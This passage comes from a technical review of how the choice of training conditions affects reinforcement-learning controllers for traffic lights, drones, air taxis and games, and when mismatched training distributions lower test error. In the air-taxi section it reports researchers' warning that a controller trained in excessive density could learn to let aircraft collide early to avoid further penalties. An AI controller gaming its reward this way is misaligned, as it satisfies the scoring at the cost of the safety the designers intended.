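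To explain the effect, Bono and colleagues compared the combinations of state and command that the two kinds of agent had tried. They measured divergence as the percentage of combinations tried by either kind that only one had tried. It was higher on average in the games where training with noise gave better results. When the two kinds had explored nearly the same combinations, training without noise was usually as good or better. MIT News suggests that the rules of a game may be easier to learn without interference. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, a video about the work, Bono and Madan (2025) compare the case where training with noise is better to a player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand in the wind.

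The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The paper also reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the divergence and the lead of the agents trained without noise. As the paper defines these quantities, a positive correlation means that the lead grows as exploration diverges, which contradicts the explanation. The researchers probably subtracted the scores in the opposite order, but the result as printed does not support their explanation. The explanation is also of limited use to a designer, who would have to train both kinds of agent before measuring the divergence.

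Randomness in training does not always do harm. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) studies urban air mobility, meaning air traffic over cities, and uses "noise" to mean aircraft sound. It found that training on several random traffic scenarios made learning more erratic and slightly slower than training on one fixed scenario, but the controllers still reached a good policy in all cases. If randomness mainly slows learning, longer training should shrink the advantage of training without it.

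*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports the opposite of the indoor-training effect in AI agents that use software tools. The researchers deliberately gave the agents ambiguous instructions and faulty tool results during training. These agents did better than conventionally trained ones in noisy tests, and the training noise improved their results in clean tests too. But when the researchers removed their method's control over how noise entered the training, all four reported scores fell below those of agents trained without noise. The study does not repeat the game experiment, but its result suggests that the findings may differ because Bono and colleagues used arbitrary noise rather than noise chosen to teach the agents something.

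The drone and game results are also compatible. Dense traffic gave the drone controller practice it needed in situations it would otherwise rarely have met. Random jumps in Pac-Man often added little experience that the agents needed, while making the effects of each command harder to learn.

### Separating the training conditions from luck

Chance differences between training runs come from the random seed, a number that starts the program's random-number generator. The seed can determine the network's initial weights, the commands the controller tries while exploring, and the order in which cars arrive. Researchers who train only one controller per condition cannot separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the seed.

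Repeated training runs solve this problem. Suppose the costs of controllers trained under the same conditions vary with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If a researcher trains one controller in each of two conditions, the difference between them has a standard error of 10 × √2, or about 14 per cent, so a 15 per cent advantage is very weak evidence that one condition is better. With n runs per condition, the standard error is 10 × √(2/n) per cent, which is about 6 per cent for five runs and 3 per cent for twenty. Testing the same two controllers for longer does not remove the variation between training runs, because it only measures those two controllers more precisely.

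Chance differences between training runs are a serious problem for the traffic-light experiment, which describes one controller for each traffic share. Six controllers and six test shares allow 30 comparisons between a mismatched controller and the matched one. If the training share made no difference, the mismatched controller would win about 15 of them by chance. A single striking pair is therefore weak evidence that training at 0.9 is better, and a designer who repeated both training runs might find the order reversed. Chance alone could also produce a large spread. If the six controllers' costs varied only by chance and followed a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and the worst would be about 2.5 standard deviations.

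Short training could make luck more important. The 100 rounds amount to about 97 simulated hours, and cars arrived during only 42 of them. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller, which ran a single junction, needed about 500 simulated hours to settle. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different learning methods, but training may have ended while the traffic-light controllers' policies were still changing a good deal.

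Chance could also have affected the drone results, in training and in testing. The shortest-way-out rule involves no training, yet its intrusion rate hardly rose when the density doubled from 25 to 50 and almost tripled when it doubled again. This irregularity suggests that chance had a fair effect on the test results, as expected when intrusions are so rare. At a rate of 2.6 per 1,000, it takes about 38,000 altitude changes to observe 100 intrusions, and even then the standard error is about 10 per cent.

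The main drone finding is harder to dismiss. Six matched controllers were trained separately, and the controller trained at 2,000 beat nearly all of them at their own densities. If training density made no difference and some runs just produced better controllers, that controller would have had a one-in-seven chance of being the best of the seven. The controller trained at 300 performed similarly, at least up to a density of 150, and Groot and colleagues had predicted the result. Both facts make luck a less likely explanation, but a few more runs at 25 and 2,000 would have been much more convincing than this indirect argument.

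A fair comparison also needs equal amounts of training, and the result can depend on the unit used to measure them. Dense traffic produces many more altitude changes per hour of simulated flight than light traffic, so two drone controllers trained for the same simulated time, one in each, would get very different amounts of practice. Bono and colleagues trained all their table-based agents for 1,000 games, but if jumping ghosts end games sooner, the agents trained with noise made fewer moves and had less to learn from.

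| | Traffic lights | Drones | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs per condition | One described | Not stated | 500, or 50 with DQN |
| Training length | 100 rounds | About 20,000 altitude changes before learning levelled off at densities of 100 to 300; not stated for 25 and 2,000 | 1,000 games, or 10,000 with DQN |
| Measure of variation between runs | None described | None for intrusion rates | Standard deviations and significance tests |

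Only the game study includes repeated runs and statistical tests. In its main comparisons, the probability that differences as large as those observed would arise by chance is below 0.001. With 500 agents in each group, even a small difference can pass such a test, so the size of the effect matters too. Bono and colleagues report that the standard deviations between agents are too small to see on their plots, although the gaps between the curves are visible. If so, the effect is large compared with the variation between runs. The indoor-training effect would then be real in at least some of these games, though this evidence doesn't make it more likely at a road junction.

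Repeated runs take a long time in larger simulations. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a study of how drones from different fleets keep apart, used five seeds and averaged the results. Each run took more than seven hours, and all the training took about 140 hours. Repeating the traffic-light experiment five times for each of the six traffic shares would take only about 45 hours on a desktop computer, at an hour and a half per run.

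## Why mismatched training can lower test error

Test error is a program's average error on new examples. Mismatched training can lower it on average, not only in lucky runs. Most of the mathematics behind this claim concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known correct answers, such as labelled photographs. Controllers learn differently, so the theory explains some of their results much better than others.

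### The argument for matching and where it fails

Training searches a set of programs, such as all possible weights of one neural network, for the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. If those examples follow the test distribution, that program should also have the lowest test error. Training on examples from a different distribution picks a program from the same set, so it can at best match that test error.

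The argument is sound if the learner has unlimited examples, minimises exactly the quantity that the test measures, and has enough computing power to find the minimum. Real training usually meets none of these conditions.

The average over a finite training set only approximates the average over the distribution. The approximation is worst for rare situations, and a matched training set contains few examples of them by design.

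Many learners also minimise something other than the test error. Some add a penalty for complicated solutions, and designers often train a controller on one reward and judge it by another, as in the traffic-light experiment. A mismatch between training and test conditions can, by chance, offset the mismatch between the training objective and the test error.

Limited computing power matters because one set of examples can contain the answer in a form that no practical program could extract, while another set makes the same answer easy to extract.

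Even with unlimited data, matching the training distribution to the test distribution does not always matter. If one candidate program is right in every situation, any training distribution that covers all the test situations will eventually lead to it. Matching helps most when the program is too small to be right everywhere and has to trade one kind of error against another. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses a simplified model of this kind, trained on several domains, or types of data. Part of the model's error comes from the domains competing for its limited capacity. Another part is noise, which for each domain depends only on the number of examples from that domain. If the model divides its capacity to minimise training error, training on the domains in their test proportions gives the best division for the test. But other proportions would usually reduce the noise,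 so the best mix is a compromise.

### Dividing a training budget

The effect of finite data is easiest to calculate when the test consists of separate kinds of situation. Suppose kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the test and a share qᵢ of the n training examples. Suppose also that the error on each kind is 1 divided by the number of training examples of that kind, or 1/(n qᵢ). The test error is then

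E(q) = Σᵢ pᵢ / (n qᵢ).

Adding a little training on kind i lowers this error at a rate of pᵢ/(n qᵢ²). At the best division, this rate is the same for every kind, because otherwise the designer could lower the error further by moving some training from one kind to another. So pᵢ/qᵢ² is constant, which makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

If p = (0.9, 0.1), the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best division is q = (0.75, 0.25). The table shows n times the error for several divisions.

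| Training share of the common kind | Error on the common kind | Error on the rare kind | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 20 | 2.95 |
| 0.90 (matched) | 1.11 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 (best) | 1.33 | 4 | 1.60 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3.73 |

Compared with matched training, the best training mix raises the error on the common kind by a fifth but cuts the error on the rare kind by 60 per cent. An equal split gives the same test error as matched training. The worst change is to favour the common kind even more than the test does. Raising its share of the training data from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the test error by almost half.

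With K kinds of situation, matched training gives an error of K/n, and the best division gives (Σᵢ √pᵢ)²/n, where pᵢ is the test share of kind i. The two errors are equal only if all the kinds are equally common. But the gain can be small, only about 2 per cent for test shares of 0.65 and 0.35.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a student who has 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90 per cent European history and 10 per cent Chinese history, two equally hard subjects. The student should spend 25 hours on Chinese history rather than 10, which lowers the expected error from 2 to 1.6 per cent. With the same split, the student could reach the original score with 20 per cent less study.

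The best division depends on how quickly errors fall with practice. If the error on each kind falls as 1/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1, the best share of practice for each kind is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+α)), where pᵢ is its share of the test. When α is smaller, learning is slower and the best division is closer to the test shares. For the same exam with α = 0.5, the student does best by spending about 81 hours on European history, which lowers the error only from 12.65 to 12.29 per cent.

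If the kinds have different values of α, the best division of the training budget can be far from the test shares. As the budget grows, nearly all of it should go to the kinds the program learns most slowly, even if they are rare in the test, because errors on the other kinds soon become negligible.

The gain can also grow with the amount of data. Medvedev and colleagues consider a program that learns each fact completely the first time it sees it, so repetition is wasted. Matched training repeats the common facts many times and misses many rare ones. If there are at least roughly as many facts as training examples, and the k-th most common fact has a test frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, the error falls as n^(−1/3) with matched training and as n^(−1/2) with the best division. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes a thousand times as many examples with matched training, but a hundred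 times as many with the best division.

### How general the mixture result is

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that, for almost any test shares, some mismatched division of the training gives lower expected test error than the matched one. The theorem requires at least three kinds of situation. The expected error on each kind must depend only on that kind's share of the training, and for at least one kind it must change with the number of examples. The learning algorithm can be anything, as long as it stays the same when the shares change. "Almost any" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so test shares picked at random would have no chance of being one.

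Matching can be best for all test shares only if the learning curves have a very particular shape. Extra training must bring the same benefit for every kind when qᵢ = pᵢ. For this to hold whatever the shares are, the error on each kind has to be −C ln qᵢ plus a constant, with the same C for every kind. Halving a kind's share would then always add the same amount to its error, and the error would become infinite as the share went to zero. But in this setting a learner's expected error stays finite even on a kind it has never seen, so C would have to be 0, which would mean that training has no effect.

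With two kinds of situation, mismatched training does not always lower test error. Suppose the test covers two facts, and the program learns each one on first sight and gets two training examples. If the first fact makes up a share p of the test and appears in each training example with probability q, the expected error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². For every value of p, this is lowest when training matches the test (q = p).

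The theorem does not determine the size of the gain or which way to shift. It also does not cover cases where training on one kind of example helps or harms performance on another. Medvedev and colleagues show that the best division of examples stays the same if this help depends only on the total number of examples, but other patterns of transfer can change it completely.

One experiment tested this idea on a small language model with about 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The model had to apply a chain of made-up operations to a digit, and some operations were much more common than others. One version trained on chains like those in the test. For the other, 30 per cent of the training mix consisted of single operations, all equally common. The mixed version reached the same error with 2.2 to 2.6 times less training text, on average over five runs. However,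 the added examples also differed in format, and practising one operation at a time may have helped regardless of how often each operation appeared. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Examples that carry more information

Mismatched training can also help when the test does not divide into separate kinds. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, argue that it can help in supervised learning whatever function the program has to learn. The dual distribution of a test distribution is the training distribution that gives the lowest expected test error for a given number of examples.

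Mismatched training can lower test error even when fitting a straight line. Suppose the true answer is y = ax, each training answer contains random noise with variance σ², and test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Least squares estimates the slope a with variance σ²/Σxᵢ², where the xᵢ are the training inputs, so inputs near zero do little to improve the estimate. If the n training inputs are spread evenly like the test inputs, the expected squared test error is about σ²/n. If they all lie at −1 or 1, it is σ²/(3n). The mismatched inputs therefore cut the error to about a third, whatever the value of a.

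This gain depends on the true relationship being linear. Suppose the true answer also contains a term cx³, where c is half the standard deviation of the noise. A line fitted at the two ends is then wrong between them, and more data at the ends doesn't correct it. Training at the ends still gives lower test error up to about 50 examples, but beyond that it is better to spread the inputs evenly. When a program is too simple to be exactly right, training on the matched distribution is eventually better as examples are added, as the usual argument predicts.

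Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for a much wider class of problems. Kernel regression predicts an answer from the training answers, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new input, as measured by a function called the kernel. Very wide neural networks can behave like kernel regression, so the formula is relevant to them too.

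The formula breaks the function to be learned into components φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which are uncorrelated under the training distribution. Under the test distribution p̃ they may overlap, and the overlap of components i and j is

Oᵢⱼ = ∫ p̃(x) φᵢ(x) φⱼ(x) dx.

If the training and test distributions match, Oᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. A mismatch adds a term to the error that can be positive or negative, depending on the overlaps and on what the program has not yet learned. Canatar and colleagues conclude that a mismatch may lower test error. But the formula's baseline is a program trained and tested on the training distribution, so a negative term may only mean that the new test is easier, and the generalisation gap has the same problem.

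The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment by fixing the test and changing the training. The task was to tell handwritten eights from nines, with every test image equally likely. They used the formula to find the best probabilities for sampling 30 training examples, and these favoured typical, clearly written digits. This choice lowered the test error in both kernel regression and a neural network. With more examples, however, the same probabilities could do worse than even sampling, and the best probabilities became more even.

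It helps to train more on typical examples in the digits experiment, but more on rare ones in the exam calculation. This is because each kind of exam question needs its own practice, whereas the program can learn something about all nines from a clearly written one. With only 30 training examples, oddly written digits are therefore less useful than clear ones.

Canatar and colleagues found a similar effect when some features did not vary at all in the training data. In one example, inputs had 120 independent features, and the answer depended strongly on 40 of them, weakly on 20 and not at all on the rest. With fewer than 60 training examples, the program did better when only the 40 important features varied in training than when all 60 relevant ones did. With plentiful data it did worse, because it could not learn about the 20 weaker features from examples in which they never varied, and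 the resulting error remained however many examples it had.

The method requires exact knowledge of the test distribution, and its derivation uses a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. It also applies to neural networks only when they behave like kernel regression.

### Whether a better learner would remove the gain

Most of these results keep the learning method fixed while the training distribution changes, so a better method might use matched data well enough to remove the advantage of mismatched training. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) considers this possibility and shows that, in at least some cases, the advantage remains even when the designer can choose the best practical learner for each training distribution.

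"Practical" here means polynomial-time, so the running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof also assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but which no efficient program can reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on it.

In one of Pérez-Guijarro's constructions, the program has to learn a function that turns a string of n bits into a single bit. A secret n-bit key determines the function. For nearly all inputs, the outputs look random to any efficient program without the key. The exceptions are n inputs whose outputs are the bits of the key.

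A learner that trains only on the special inputs soon learns the whole key and can then calculate every other output. If the test uses all inputs equally often, matched training almost never includes a special input; for 100-bit inputs, the chance is less than 1 in 10²⁸ per example. No efficient learner can therefore do much better than guessing with matched training.

The construction is artificial, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural problems have the same property. The result also depends on the limit on computing time. Without that limit, the learner could test every possible key and learn the function from a number of matched examples polynomial in the problem's size.

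This standard ignores smaller savings, such as needing a third as many examples. In *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (September 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues measure the savings and find an advantage that does not depend on limited computing power. They study regression with many input features, some of which vary a lot in the target data and others very little. A program learns slowly about a feature that hardly varies, even if the feature affects the answer. These features vary more in the shifted data, but the function to be learned is the same.

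Wu and colleagues calculate the minimax error, the lowest worst-case error that any learning method can guarantee. With n training examples, it falls as n^(−2s/(1+2s)) for target data and, if δ is between 0 and 1, as n^(−2s/(1+2s−δ)) for shifted data. Here s describes how smooth the function is, and δ describes how much more the weak features vary in the shifted data. If s = 1 and δ = 0.5, a thousand times more data cuts the error about 100-fold with target data and about 250-fold with shifted data. Since the calculation covers all possible methods, the gain can't be due to a poor choice of method.

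The benefit of shifted data depends on the direction of the shift. If the weak features vary even less in the shifted data than in the target data, a designer needs far more shifted examples than target examples before the shifted ones speed up learning at all.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues examine when a model trained on both data sets improves faster than one trained on either alone. Their theory requires δ to be above 1 and the number of shifted examples to grow more slowly than the number of target examples, though not too slowly. They then trained a language model with 81.5 million parameters on target text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and on text from other sources. Combining the data helped when the amount of other text grew as the 1.25th power of the amount of target text, but gave no noticeable benefit at powers of 0.75 or 1.75. The experiment agrees with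 the theory that only certain growth rates help. But at a power of 1.25 the other text grew faster than the target text, while the simplified theory requires it to grow more slowly.

### What carries over to learned controllers

After a thousand hours of quiet traffic, a traffic-light controller learns very little from another quiet hour, but it may still learn a lot from an hour of heavy traffic. Mistakes also cause more delay in heavy traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that rush hours make up 10 per cent of the test, and that for the same amount of training the excess waiting time is nine times as high in a rush hour as in a quiet one. If the excess waiting time in each kind of hour is Aᵢ/(n qᵢ), where n is the total amount of training, qᵢ is that kind's share of it and Aᵢ is a constant, then the best qᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢAᵢ), where pᵢ is that kind's share of the test. Each kind should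 then get half of the training, which makes the expected excess waiting time 64 per cent lower than with matched training.

The numbers should not be taken literally, because RL differs from supervised learning in ways that affect the formula. In supervised learning, a designer can choose exactly how many examples of each kind to include. In RL, that number also depends on the controller's changing policy, so adding rush-hour traffic does not guarantee a fixed amount of practice with long queues. Successive states are also closely related, so a thousand steps in one traffic jam provide much less information than a thousand independent examples. Medvedev and colleagues let n stand for either examples or training steps, but their learning curves ignore the order of training, which matters in RL because what a controller learns early affects what it experiences later.

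Errors also spread between situations through the value estimates, so practice in heavy traffic can improve or worsen a controller's behaviour in light traffic. Medvedev and colleagues list tabular RL, which stores each state separately, among the tasks where a program memorises individual items, but a neural network uses the same weights for all states.

Wu and colleagues assume that the right answer stays the same in the shifted data. This assumption often fails at a junction, where the best command for the same queue can change with the arrival rate. A controller that cannot observe that rate would learn the wrong command from mismatched traffic, and more training would reinforce the error. The assumption is more reasonable for drones that see their closest neighbours, because the way to avoid a nearby drone depends less on the traffic elsewhere.

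One general result may still hold despite these differences. Without assuming separate learning curves, Medvedev and colleagues prove that either some mismatched mix is better for almost all test shares or the errors satisfy an exact mathematical condition. To apply this to RL, a designer can count each simulated day as one example, rather than each time step, and draw the days independently from a fixed set of traffic types. Everything the controller does during a day then counts as part of the learning algorithm, which the theorem allows to be anything. A learner that always found the best possible controller for its training mix would satisfy the exact condition, but real RL programs rarely come close. Applying the theorem to RL in this way is an inference, and the theorem does not show how large the gain is or which mix achieves it.

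None of these papers analyses the controllers described earlier, so any explanation of a particular controller is also an inference. The mixture formula fits the traffic-light result poorly. If through traffic and farm-road traffic were separate, equally difficult kinds of situation, the best training share for a test at 0.65 would be about 0.58, and training at 0.9 would more than double the error. Training at 0.9 would reduce the error only if, after the same amount of practice, the error on through traffic were more than nine times as high as on farm-road traffic. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it. Both kinds of car also share the same queues, so they are not really separate tasks. In addition, the theorems describe averages over many training runs, while the experiment covers only one controller per share.

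The drone result fits much better, because the formula favours extra practice with rare situations where mistakes are serious, and dense traffic provides that practice. The games that agents learned better without noise are closer to a case described by Canatar and colleagues, in which removing variation from the training data helped a program with few examples learn the important features sooner. Medvedev and colleagues also mention cleaner data as a possible benefit of mismatched training, separate from the one they analyse.

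Longer training would help to test these explanations. In the exam example, the gap between matched and best training is 0.4/n, so it halves whenever the amount of training doubles. If a mismatched controller's lead shrinks in this way, a shortage of useful experience probably caused it. If the lead persists, the cause is more likely something that more data cannot fix, such as a reward that differs from the test score or a learning method that converges on a poor policy.

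## Ways to choose the training conditions

A designer can train a controller at the expected traffic load, train it at a heavier one, draw the traffic at random from a wide range, or let a program choose the traffic during training. No method is best for every junction, partly because the best choice depends on how often surges occur and how much they matter compared with ordinary days.

### One expected load

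The simplest method is to estimate the usual traffic and train on that alone. This assumes that the estimate is good, or that small errors in it do little harm. The assumption held well enough for Alsaqabi's controller, which trained on weekday traffic and still outperformed actuated control with 15 per cent more cars.

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger problem in a simulated grid of nine junctions modelled on central Athens. In the training traffic, 400 cars an hour entered from each of twelve edge roads and headed for the other eleven in equal numbers. The researchers tested the controller on eight patterns with 5,000 cars an hour, only 4 per cent more than in training. On the seven invented patterns, between 60 and 77 cars were queuing on average. On the eighth, taken from recorded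 Athens traffic, the average was 105. The recorded pattern was fairly balanced, like the training traffic, so the longer queue would have been hard to predict from it. A retrained version of the controller, described below, cut this queue to 33 cars, so most of the queue was avoidable.

### A heavier load

The designer can instead train the controller on a multiple of the expected traffic. This assumes that commands learned in heavy traffic also work in light traffic, and that the controller can still learn a good policy in heavy traffic. Both were largely true of the drones trained at extreme density, but in a study of air taxis, the controller did not learn a good policy in heavy traffic.

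Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, simulated aircraft on three fixed routes that merge or cross at two points. The learned controller could lower an aircraft's speed, raise it or leave it unchanged. A separate scheduling program kept aircraft on the ground so that no more than a set number would reach either point within 200 seconds. The researchers trained controllers with this limit set to 6, 8, 10 or 30, where 30 amounted to no limit.

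At a capacity of 6, the policy settled after 30,000 simulated schedules of 30 flights each. At 8, it was still changing after as many as 120,000. At 10, aircraft often came within 500 metres of each other but rarely within 150, the study's definition of a near miss. At 30, penalties for near misses still dominated the controller's cost, so it had failed at its main task.

Chen and colleagues warn that a controller trained at excessive density can learn to hold every aircraft in the air, or even to let aircraft collide early and so escape further penalties. The reward function deducted one point for a near miss and a little for each step of flight, each change of speed and each step within 500 metres of another aircraft. If finishing a flight through heavy traffic would lose 1.5 points in small penalties, a collision that loses one point and ends the flight gives a better score, but not in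 light traffic, where the rest of the flight might lose only 0.3 points. The researchers present both behaviours as possibilities, and the near misses at a capacity of 30 could also come from a controller that never learned to avoid them.

Training in extremely dense traffic may have helped in the drone study because most of the other drones flew straight and the controller was not penalized for taking longer. In the air-taxi study, every aircraft followed the policy still being learned, and none could leave its route.

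For later tests, Chen and colleagues chose the controller trained at a capacity of 10, the highest with very few near misses. Their safety target was at most 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours. The controller met it up to a capacity of 7, with an estimated 0.66 collisions, but the estimate rose to 3.70 at 8 and 23.49 at 10. A simple rule-based method met the target only up to 4. These estimates assume that a separate collision-avoidance system, which was not in the simulation, would prevent 99.5 per cent of near misses.

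The controller therefore trained in heavier traffic than it could safely handle, and the scheduling program would keep real traffic at a safe level. Chen and colleagues say that controllers trained in crowded conditions generally also work in lighter ones, while the reverse may not hold. However, they did not run the controllers trained at 6 and 8 in the same tests, so the benefit of training at 10 is unknown.

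### Average cost, worst cost and regret

A designer who knew exactly how each controller would perform would still have to choose between them. The table compares three controllers in three ways, using invented costs.

| Training load | Cost at low test load | Cost at medium test load | Cost at high test load | Average, frequent surges | Average, rare surges | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
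| Low | 10 | 30 | 90 | 32 | 13.2 | 90 | 45 |
| Medium | 12 | 24 | 60 | 25.2 | 13.92 | 60 | 15 |
| High | 14 | 22 | 45 | 22.6 | 15.26 | 45 | 4 |

The average weights each cost by the share of time spent at that load. When surges are frequent, the shares of low, medium and high load are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the high-trained controller has the lowest average, although it does worst at low load, the most common. When surges are rare, the shares are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and the low-trained controller has the lowest average.

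The best choice of controller changes at quite a low share of high load. If the load is always either low or high, the low-trained controller has the lowest average cost when high load takes up less than about 6 per cent of the time. Above about 12 per cent, the high-trained controller is best. Between these shares, the medium-trained controller is best, although it does not have the lowest cost at any single load.

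Worst cost ignores these shares. So does regret, which is the gap between a controller's cost and the lowest achievable cost in the same condition:

regret(r,k) = Perf(r,k) − lowest achievable cost in k.

In the table, the lowest achievable cost at each load is that of the best of the three controllers. The high-trained controller is best on both criteria, but the criteria can disagree. If its cost at low load were 40 instead of 14, its worst cost would still be 45, the lowest of the three, but its largest regret would be 30, so the medium-trained controller would be better on regret. This is because regret includes avoidable delay on a quiet day, which doesn't affect the worst cost as long as busy days are worse.

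An average is the natural choice for a road authority that wants to reduce total delay and has good traffic records. Without such records, the authority has to guess the weights. Pei and colleagues report the worst case and an average that weights their eight patterns equally, which in effect assumes that all eight are equally common. Using the worst cost or regret requires no such assumption, but a condition that may occur once in ten years can then determine the choice.

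### A wide random range

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new conditions from a fixed range for each training episode. The designer needs to know only the range, but a single policy then has to work across all of it. Kwesiga and colleagues used a small version of the same idea when they trained their controller on three traffic patterns.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, trained their controller on a very wide range of traffic flows. For each 20-minute episode, they drew a starting flow between 0 and 6,000 cars an hour and an ending flow within 1,500 of it, and split the traffic randomly among the twelve incoming lanes. The junction began to saturate at about 3,000 cars an hour, so about half the range exceeded what it could comfortably handle.

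They tested one learned controller on 150 simulated hours of traffic and compared it with conventional methods whose settings they had tuned separately for each hour. The strongest of these was max-pressure, a relative of MaxWeight that also counts queues on the roads leading out. The table gives the percentage of cars that got through before the hour ended.

| Cars per hour | Max-pressure | Learned controller |
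|---|---|---|
| 500–1,500 | 97.59 | 97.76 |
| 1,500–2,500 | 97.54 | 97.95 |
| 2,500–3,500 | 95.91 | 97.76 |
| 3,500–4,500 | 88.84 | 92.88 |
| 4,500–5,500 | 81.75 | 86.27 |

Yan and colleagues trained another controller for a real junction in Freiburg, using random traffic with half the maximum flow. On a recorded day with up to 1,740 cars an hour, the controller cut average travel time by nearly 30 per cent compared with the conventional methods, which they had tuned to that day.

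This is strong evidence that one controller can handle a wide range of traffic, but weaker evidence for randomisation itself, because Yan and colleagues did not train a controller on a narrower range and also used a new reward. The reward gave credit for each car that got through, and more for cars that had taken longer. Ignoring travel time worked better in light traffic, giving it full weight worked better in dense traffic, and giving it a small weight worked best overall. A designer who widens the range of training conditions may therefore have to compromise on the reward as well as the policy.

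Randomisation can also cover conditions other than demand. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways to prepare signal controllers for changes such as faulty sensors, delayed commands and different driving behaviour, using ten road networks and keeping demand the same. The most effective methods generally estimated what had changed, for example by inferring the true number of cars from a noisy sensor reading, instead of training the controller to be insensitive to the change. Results varied widely between networks, and in some cases every method did more harm than good.

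The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because in the tests of driving behaviour, randomised training used no data from the target simulation, while the rival methods ran 100 episodes that included it. The comparison still suggests that a controller might gain more from measuring the current arrival rate than from practising at every possible rate, but this is an inference, since the arrival rates in this study never changed. Another option is to adapt to each new scenario, as MetaLight does.

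### A range that widens automatically

Automatic domain randomisation usually means that the range of training conditions grows as the controller improves. Training might start with 900 to 1,100 cars an hour. The program regularly tests the controller at both ends. It moves an end outwards if performance there passes a set threshold, and back if performance drops too far.

At a junction, waiting times rise with load under any policy, so a fixed threshold on waiting time would stop the range from growing at some load even if the controller were perfect. A better threshold might compare the controller with actuated control at the same load.

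Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Dynamic Resource Allocation via Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, use the same name for a procedure with a fixed range. Their controller sets the processor frequency of a server that forwards mobile network traffic. The server drops data packets if the frequency is too low and wastes power if it is too high. The researchers divided the possible packet rates into K intervals and generated a short traffic sequence for each of the K² pairs of starting and ending intervals. They trained on these sequences one after another and saved a copy of the policy after each. In use, the program picks a saved policy whose training sequence covered the current packet rate and had the same upward or downward trend.

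After training on 25 artificial sequences that lasted 18 seconds, the system dropped no packets in two three-hour sequences it had not trained on. It used at least 14.5 per cent less power than fixed frequencies did. But it also replaced commands that were too low, using a table of frequencies that had worked well in training, much as a runtime shield would. The result therefore can't be credited to randomised training alone.

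### Curricula

A curriculum presents the training conditions in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. It assumes that what a controller learns in easy conditions remains useful in hard ones.

In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher chooses conditions for the controller, its student. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher values all conditions equally and so chooses at random. Other teachers look for conditions with high regret. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) gives the resulting goal for the student as

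min over π of [max over θ and π* of Regret^θ(π, π*)],

where π is the student's policy, θ is a training condition and π* is the best policy for that condition.

Nobody knows π*, so teachers have to estimate regret from the student's own errors and results. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging conditions, and that larger environments make this worse. For tasks that a student either passes or fails, a teacher can look for conditions the student passes only some of the time instead of estimating regret. If the chance of passing is p, a suitable score is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and zero when the student always fails or always passes. Waiting time at a junction is a matter of degree, so a designer would first have to decide what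 counts as a pass.

*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) used a curriculum to train a simulated self-driving car to handle junctions. Compared with fixed and randomised training, the curriculum increased successful runs by 9 per cent in light traffic and 21 per cent in dense traffic.

The results for traffic signals are less encouraging. Satheesh, Powell and Wei (2025), in *cMALC-D*, compared training in a single environment with domain randomisation and four curricula, using five random seeds for each. The environments differed in vehicle properties such as top speed, braking and the gap between cars, but not in demand. Of the curricula, PLR returns to environments where the controller's predictions were poor, ACCEL makes small changes to such environments, and SPACE prefers environments where the controller predicts that it will improve. In the fourth, also called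 cMALC-D, a language model uses the recent results to propose the next environment. The table gives average travel times in new environments.

| Training method | Jinan, 3 junctions | Hangzhou | Jinan, 12 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single environment | 816 | 710 | 830 |
| Domain randomisation | 866 | 638 | 977 |
| PLR | 842 | 611 | 993 |
| ACCEL | 861 | 615 | 1,077 |
| SPACE | 939 | 589 | 900 |
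| cMALC-D | 809 | 587 | 816 |

Satheesh and colleagues conclude that controllers need structured curricula to generalise, but only the Hangzhou results support this. In both Jinan networks, domain randomisation and three of the four curricula did worse than training in a single environment. The language model's curriculum led there by less than 2 per cent, well within the reported uncertainty. The researchers attribute the poor results of randomisation to abrupt changes between random environments. Another possible reason is that every method used the same 500 episodes, so those with more environments had fewer episodes in each.

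### Worst-case training

Worst-case training repeatedly searches for the conditions in which the current controller performs worst and trains it on those. It assumes that the designer can list the conditions that matter, because the search cannot find an unlisted condition, such as a surge.

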